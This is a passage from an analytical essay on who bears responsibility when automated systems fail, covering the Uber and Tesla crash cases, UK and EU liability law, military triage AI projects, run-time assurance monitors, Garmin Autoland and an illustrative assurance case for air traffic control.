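The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, and it attributed these failures to a weak safety culture. It also mentioned that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the state had not overseen testing sufficiently. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed that Vasquez was not watching.

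Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already paid compensation to members of Herzberg's family in a private settlement. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez, the only one to face criminal punishment, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

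Vasquez deserved some blame. Watching the road was her job, she could have braked, and nothing forced her to look at her phone. But people do this kind of task badly, as Uber could have known from decades of research on automation. By Porter and colleagues' criteria, her role was hardly fair, because Uber had given her so little support. She was a moral crumple zone because prosecutors punished her for her share of a failure that investigators had also traced to Uber.

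The Swiss court had convicted managers in a similar situation. Nielsen was dead, so prosecutors could not blame him alone, and they had evidence that specific managers had tolerated a dangerous practice. The difference in technology probably had little effect on the outcome. A principle of accountability would make such prosecutions easier if it required companies to record who decides to reduce a crew or disable the brakes.

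### Fault by percentage: Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide fault numerically for a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone. He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

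McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make them pay attention. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, 67% responsible.

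Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share of total losses of about $129 million:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total to about $243 million. The percentage of fault assigned to Tesla therefore determined less than a fifth of what the company has to pay.

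Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July, when several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because the jury's fault percentages compare the parties' contributions to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company with a third of the fault could still have been reckless. The Foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is the relevant one.

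The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief with the broader objection that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepts that objection, manufacturers will have less reason to build better driver monitoring than their competitors.

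The verdict is a counterexample to the moral crumple zone, because the jury did not put all the blame on a distracted driver who had admitted his mistake. The jury did not let the manufacturer off lightly, although Awad and Levine's team had feared that juries might. But a single verdict under appeal cannot show what other juries will do.

Dividing fault by percentage is a practical way to compensate people for harm. A jury doesn't have to choose one culprit, and it can make a company pay even if the operator was mostly to blame. But the jury in the Tesla case had no formula for reaching 33%, and another jury might have chosen 20% or 50%. The percentage also doesn't show what Tesla should have done differently, so a regulator would learn more from the trial evidence.

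### Why a few accidents are weak evidence

Investigators study cases where something went badly wrong. If a controller rejects a bad heading and nobody is hurt, there is usually no inquiry or lawsuit. Accidents therefore cannot show how often human oversight works or whether an automated system is safer than the people it replaced. Elish herself notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

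Studies of crashes alone leave out crews who handled the same fault successfully. One Lion Air crew dealt with the faulty MCAS and landed, and the public would probably never have heard of that flight if the next one, with a different crew, had not crashed. Near-miss reports would help to fill this gap, but people are less likely to file them if they expect to be blamed.

Court cases are an even more selective sample. Boeing settled dozens of claims confidentially, and families with weak evidence may never sue. The cases that reach a verdict tend to involve severe harm and a defendant who can pay. A verdict also depends on the local law and on whom prosecutors decide to charge, so it does not measure who deserved blame. The court cases described here all arose from transport accidents that happened before 2020, and none of those accidents involved a system built on a foundation model.

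### Deciding liability in advance

Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by deciding before an accident who will be liable. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars the government has authorised as self-driving. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for the car's driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

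The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals them to. The car has to give them enough time, but if they ignore the signal, they become liable for what happens after that time runs out. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

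This matches responsibility to control better than the prosecution of Vasquez did, but it would not have protected her, because the immunity covers only authorised vehicles, not test cars with safety drivers. It would not have protected McGee either, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. The Act is clearest where the machine has full control, as in version C. Ordinary law still applies to people who share control with a machine, who are most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones.

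The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules will apply to products marketed after that date. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

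A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates or machine learning under its control. This answers part of Matthias's argument, since the manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because the system learned the fault later. It may still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Where the defence succeeds, a family might have nobody to blame and receive no compensation from the manufacturer.

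The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain. It does not make a hospital or an air traffic service liable for using a system carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring claims for careless use by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presuming that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Medsker and Virmani see the withdrawal as part of a retreat from accountability. Their view overlooks what the Product Liability Directive adds, but they are right that the withdrawal leaves a gap.

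After a collision in version C, a bereaved family in the EU could therefore sue the detector's manufacturer without proving carelessness. To hold the air traffic service liable for letting the detector send headings alone, the family would have to rely on national law and usually prove that the service was at fault.

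## Attempts to build the principles into working systems

To make accidents less likely by applying an ethical principle, engineers have to turn the principle into a requirement, build it into the system and test whether it works. Several prominent attempts have not got past the first or second step. The one that has gone furthest, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, dealt with a much easier ethical problem than battlefield triage or air traffic control.

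### A triage drone that leaves the decision to the medic

ATRACT is a British research project to develop a drone that helps medics find and prioritise casualties on a battlefield. Enemy drones have made it harder to evacuate the wounded by helicopter and more dangerous for medics to search for them. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended system. The drone would locate injured soldiers with thermal and visual cameras, collect their vital signs and send this information to the medic and a command post. AI models would assess how severe the injuries are, and the medic would decide whom to treat first.

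The project team took the UK Ministry of Defence's five principles as a minimum and added beneficence, justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) from medical ethics. It turned these eight principles into a two-part checklist. A short table records whether the developers have addressed each principle fully, partly or not at all, and a longer set of instructions requires them to document how.

Some items in the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, are specific enough for an outsider to check. The checklist rules out any mode in which the drone acts as a lethal weapon. Developers must be able to trace which data and which model produced a recommendation, and medics must be able to reject it. The team must also map who is responsible from design to deployment, including developers, testers, managers and users. Other items are much looser. The drone must not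 discriminate by race, sex or age, but the developers define fairness themselves, and the checklist sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

Lee and colleagues suggest that testers could set thresholds for triage time, accuracy for different wounds and the medic's workload, but they give no figures. They point out that losing five of ten casualties might be a poor result in a quiet area, while saving one of ten under fire might be a success. That is a good reason not to judge a medic by a fixed survival rate, but the team could still set a minimum share of casualties that the drone must find at night, or for each skin tone.

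The data for such a test are hard to collect because wounded people on a battlefield can rarely give informed consent to the use of their images. The team also considered artificial images, but safeguards in large language models stopped it from generating pictures of injuries, which made it harder to check the system being tested for bias.

The two documents also conflict over who can override what. The checklist lets medics override the system, while the paper proposes casualty-priority rules that nobody can override, to protect the drone from an enemy who imitates a commander's voice. Both could work if the fixed rules applied only to the drone's ranking of casualties and the medic remained free to ignore it, but the developers would need to say so.

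The checklist's disclaimer is a more serious problem because it makes the human operator responsible for the final legal and ethical judgements. A medic under fire may have no way to check a ranking before acting on it. If the ranking was wrong because of poor training data, the map of responsibilities should lead an investigator to the developers, but the disclaimer holds the medic responsible.

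When Lee and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, the drone had not reached the testing phase, and they did not intend to deploy this version. They had trained models to process vital signs and had written the checklist, but did not yet know whether using the checklist produced a better drone, which they planned to examine during testing. They expect later triage drones to be more autonomous, perhaps fully so, but do not address the ethical problems of those drones.

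### In the Moment and triage without a person in the loop

The US programme addressed the problem that ATRACT avoided. In its call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA sought algorithms that could take over difficult decisions, such as combat triage, with the human off the loop, and excluded approaches that would need a person in or on the loop to make those decisions.

DARPA's starting point was that experts often disagree about triage, so developers have no agreed set of right answers for testing an algorithm. It proposed to base trust on resemblance to a trusted person instead:

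1. Experienced medics choose between options in a series of triage scenarios.
2. Researchers use their answers to measure attributes such as willingness to take risks.
3. Developers adjust an algorithm so that its choices reflect the attributes of a group of medics, or of one medic.
4. An alignment score, from 0 to 1, measures how close the match is.
5. Other medical professionals compare the algorithm's decisions with those of an unadjusted version and say which they would rather delegate to.

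The call set a target for professionals to prefer the adjusted algorithm 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second, although another passage gives the second figure as 80%. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues from the programme's evaluation team report that 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, chose the adjusted algorithm over the unadjusted one in 85% of forced choices.

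The link between alignment and trust was much weaker. The correlation between the alignment score and participants' trust ratings was 0.22 when the algorithm matched them on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. The higher figure accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.23 squared). DARPA had hoped for 0.3 and later 0.5, but on a different measure of correlation, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

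These results show that developers can make an algorithm imitate a medic's priorities and that medics tend to prefer one that does. McVay and colleagues report no outcomes for real or simulated patients, so the results cannot show whether delegating would save lives.

Two of the four attributes also raise the question of which priorities an algorithm should copy. "Affiliation focus" is the extent to which a medic favours patients from their own military unit, and "merit focus" concerns how far patients are morally responsible for what happened. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and ATRACT's checklist would put a badly wounded civilian ahead of an allied soldier with lesser injuries. An algorithm that copied a medic's loyalty to their unit could score highly on alignment and still put patients in the wrong order. Developers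 would need to build in the legal limits first and use alignment only for choices within them.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the British trials of October 2025 with the programme's tools. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterwards that it was an AI system. Hiding this kept prejudice against machines from affecting the answers, but the trial therefore measured willingness to delegate to a supposed medic, and some participants might have refused if they had known. The announcement gives no results.

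In one example from DARPA's call, the commander of a field hospital adjusts an algorithm to match their own priorities before using it, and would likely be held responsible for its decisions. The commander would know the algorithm's general priorities, which is more than many of Wood's handlers might know. But even if the algorithm matched those priorities in test scenarios, the commander might not foresee how it would treat an unusual injury.

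The programme also promised a draft certification model setting out when an armed force should approve such an algorithm, but McVay and colleagues do not present one. The programme's public description has also become more modest. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes the aim as supporting human decision-makers. Kitware also says that the second phase extends the work to cybersecurity, whereas the plan in the 2022 call was to move on to mass-casualty triage.

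### Design properties for human control

Neither project fully specifies what control people must keep. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) try to specify this for AI systems in general. They use the theory's two conditions, tracking and tracing, to derive four properties for designers to aim for. The last column of the table applies these properties to version C of the air traffic example.

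| Property | What designers have to do | Question for version C |
|---|---|---|
| A defined moral domain | State the morally significant situations in which the system may act, and keep it within them | Does the detector hand over when an aircraft declares an emergency? |
| Compatible representations | Give people and the system adequate, matching pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | Do the detector and the controller have the same aircraft in view? |
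| Responsibility in proportion to control | Match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority to control the system | Can the controller turn the aircraft back in time, and are they allowed to? |
| Links to responsible people | Connect the system's actions to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible | Can an investigator trace the heading to the manager who authorised the detector to send it? |

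The third property is the most useful because it treats a moral crumple zone as a design fault. If a new version of the detector leaves the controller less time to intervene, the employer must either restore that time or hold the controller responsible for less.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but they do not build or test a system. A designer also cannot tell from the properties how much control is enough. For example, a controller with ten seconds to act has more control than one with five, but both could have too little.

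### Asking operators what they could control

Operators can help identify where human control is insufficient. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) argues that armed forces can "cook" good people by putting them in positions where they cannot decide properly but will take the blame. To detect such positions before deployment, Devitt adapts the critical decision method, an interview technique in which people review a decision they made.

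Interviewers use the new questions to ask the operator when they felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when they felt capable of making the decision. They also ask what caused each feeling to change. Researchers would also use existing tests to measure whether the operator understood the situation.

An employer could use the questions after a simulator session with version C. A controller might say that they felt responsible for a near miss but had not felt free or able to prevent it. Devitt would see a risk of moral injury, in which people take on more responsibility than is reasonable and suffer for it. If the controller instead said that they could have acted but felt it was the detector's job, that would suggest moral disengagement. In the first case, the controller would need more control or a smaller role. In the second, they would need training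 or a more active part in the work.

The answers are evidence of what operators feel, which can differ from what they are responsible for. A controller may feel guilty about a heading that nobody could have corrected, or feel capable until the first real emergency. Devitt suggests that the answers may predict how later inquiries would assign responsibility. This needs testing, especially because in the bank experiments, participants who judged themselves answered differently from those who judged somebody else. Devitt presents the questions as a proposal and calls for more research.

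### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance adds simpler software that checks what a complex system is about to do and intervenes if necessary. This can stop a bad output while the system is running, which interviews and design properties cannot do because they improve a system only before use. Engineers can verify a small monitor and a simple backup action even if they cannot completely verify a neural network.

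Lyons and colleagues explain the method with Auto-GCAS, which the US Air Force introduced on F-16 fighters in 2014 to stop them from flying into the ground. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape manoeuvre, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the pilot has almost run out of time to escape, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. By late 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

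With Auto-GCAS, the complex system under supervision is the human pilot. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person stands ready to override a machine. It works because a pilot who has blacked out cannot override a machine. The pilot can still switch Auto-GCAS off in case of a false alarm.

A monitor can also use a formula to separate safe states from unsafe ones, such as one for the minimum safe distance to the car ahead at a given speed. When the software intervenes, it can make the smallest change that keeps the system safe rather than switch to a fixed backup, for example by steering slightly to one side instead of braking hard.

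In version C, a monitor could check each heading before the detector sends it. For two aircraft at the same height, the calculation is short. Let r be the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and v its relative velocity if the first aircraft follows the new heading. The time until they are closest, t, and the distance between them at that moment, d, are:

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

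d = |r + v × t|

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Suppose the second aircraft is 24 nautical miles ahead and 4 to the side, and the gap ahead is closing by 16 nautical miles a minute. Then r is (24, 4), v is (−16, 0), and t is 384 / 256, or 1.5 minutes. At that moment the aircraft are 4 nautical miles apart. If the rules require at least 5, the monitor rejects the heading.

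Engineers can prove that the software does this calculation correctly, but not that it has every aircraft in its data. If a radar fault hides the third aircraft from both the detector and the monitor, the monitor will approve the fatal heading. The monitor therefore needs a second source of positions, such as the signals that aircraft broadcast.

Rejecting a heading also leaves the original conflict between aircraft unsolved. An F-16 can usually avoid the ground by climbing, but no single manoeuvre is always safe in a crowded sector. The backup might have to be a simpler program that solves conflicts by fixed rules and alerts the controller. It would also have to avoid issuing instructions that contradict TCAS, which is what the controller did over Überlingen.

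Run-time assurance works best for requirements that engineers can state exactly. Lyons and colleagues doubt that it can enforce ethical theories, and ask whether a car may cut off another driver to avoid hitting the car ahead.

### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's emergency Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, makes autonomous decisions. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands and stops on the runway. The citation for a 2020 aviation prize, quoted in King Air Magazine, called it the first certified system of its kind to work "without human intervention".

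Garmin Autoland's first reported emergency use came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, as McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. Autoland took over and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reports that two pilots and no passengers were on board.

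The system's automated radio message incorrectly reported that the pilot was incapacitated, and early reports repeated the error. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, both pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, praised their "exceptional judgment" in a statement that Thurber (2025) quotes in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*. These details come from the operator and the press. The FAA's initial statement confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had activated, but an official investigation could still change the account.

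The landing was therefore a less severe test than it first appeared. Two qualified people were on the loop and could have taken over, but they judged the machine to be the safer choice. One success is also weak evidence of how often the system would fail. The radio message shows why transparency matters, because a controller who believes nobody on board can fly may stop trying to reach the crew.

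People had made most of the important choices long before the flight:

| Choice | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| When the system takes over, and how it chooses an airport | Garmin's designers | During development |
| Whether it is safe enough to act without a pilot | The FAA, on evidence from Garmin | First in 2020 |
| Whether this aircraft should have it | The aircraft's owner | By February 2025, when Blackhawk Aerospace installed it |
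| Whether to let it finish the landing | The two pilots | 20 December 2025, during the flight |

The choice of airport is partly ethical. A long runway near a city may be safer for the people on board but more dangerous for people on the ground than a short one in the countryside. Garmin's designers had to decide how to weigh such factors, and people under the flight path had no say except through the regulator.

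Autoland avoids many of the difficulties that the triage projects faced. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal, and engineers can measure whether the aircraft stopped safely on the runway. Handing over control is easy to justify when nobody on board can fly, because the alternative is almost certain death. Version C lacks this justification because a competent controller is already at work, so the employer would have to show that the detector improves on that controller.

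### A fragment of an assurance case for version C

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement in a stated use. Safety engineers have used such arguments for decades. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends them to ethics.

Porter, Habli and colleagues propose a pattern for arguing that using a particular system for a particular purpose is ethically acceptable in its context. Whoever makes that claim has to identify the people affected and argue that the system benefits them, that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable and that the system does not unduly restrict their autonomy. To meet the requirement of justice, the person making the claim also has to show that the benefits, risks and restrictions are fairly distributed. Transparency supports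 all of these arguments, because outsiders need information to challenge them. The researchers illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service, not a case that a regulator has accepted.

The fragment below covers only the risk of harm in version C, and all its numbers are invented. The employer claims that bad headings will rarely go uncorrected, and breaks this down into four smaller claims.

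| Step | Claim | Evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The detector acts only in approved conditions | Tests and logs of its automatic shut-off | Ordinary software testing can supply it |
| 2 | At most 1 heading in 10,000 is bad | About 30,000 trial headings, none of them bad | The statistics are standard, but the trial traffic must resemble real traffic |
| 3 | The monitor stops at least 99% of bad headings | A proof of its logic, and about 300 inserted errors, all stopped | Usable if the inserted errors resemble real ones |
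| 4 | The controller corrects at least 80% of the rest in time | Simulator trials with inserted errors | **No accepted evidence** |

For step 2, the manufacturer could let the detector calculate headings for several months without sending them. If the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no bad heading in 30,000 would be only about 5%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the rate is lower. This method could not test a much stricter claim. Supporting a rate of 1 in ten million would require a clean record over 30 million headings, or 250 years at 10,000 a month.

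The employer can reach a low rate sooner by combining the steps. With 10,000 headings a month, the number of bad headings that nobody corrects is:

10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 a month

This is one every 500 months, or about 42 years. The multiplication is valid only if each check works equally well on the errors the previous one missed. A missing aircraft that caused both the detector and the monitor to fail would break that assumption.

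The 42 years also depend on step 4. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain why such a step is hard to support. Aircraft makers study how crews react to failures, but the industry has no established consensus document on how to validate assumptions about those reactions or what justification they need. A standards committee has begun drafting reports on the subject, following a request regulators made after the 737 MAX accidents. The paper concerns cockpits, but an employer who wanted to use a controller's reactions as evidence would face a similar problem.

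Better simulators would only partly solve this problem. If steps 2 and 3 hold, a bad heading reaches an aircraft about once every eight years. A trial that inserts ten errors in an afternoon cannot reproduce the attention of a controller who has not seen one for eight years, because controllers in the trial expect errors and people tend to check a consistently accurate system less carefully.

If the employer includes step 4 anyway, it creates what Neogi and colleagues call an authority–responsibility mismatch. The detector has the authority to send the heading, while the controller is responsible for the result and has the extra task of monitoring. After a collision, the employer could cite the 80% in its own assurance case as proof that the controller should have caught the mistake.

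The employer could instead leave step 4 out of the calculation and keep the controller for failures that nobody anticipated. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure. People can be valuable in such situations even if nobody can predict how often they will succeed.

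Without step 4, the case would have to justify one uncorrected bad heading about every eight years. Many of these headings would not lead to a collision, because the other aircraft might be far enough away or TCAS might separate them. The employer could reduce the number further by making the monitor stricter or restricting the detector to quieter airspace. Testing can estimate the remaining risk, but the employer and the regulator still have to decide whether it is fair to ask passengers to bear it.
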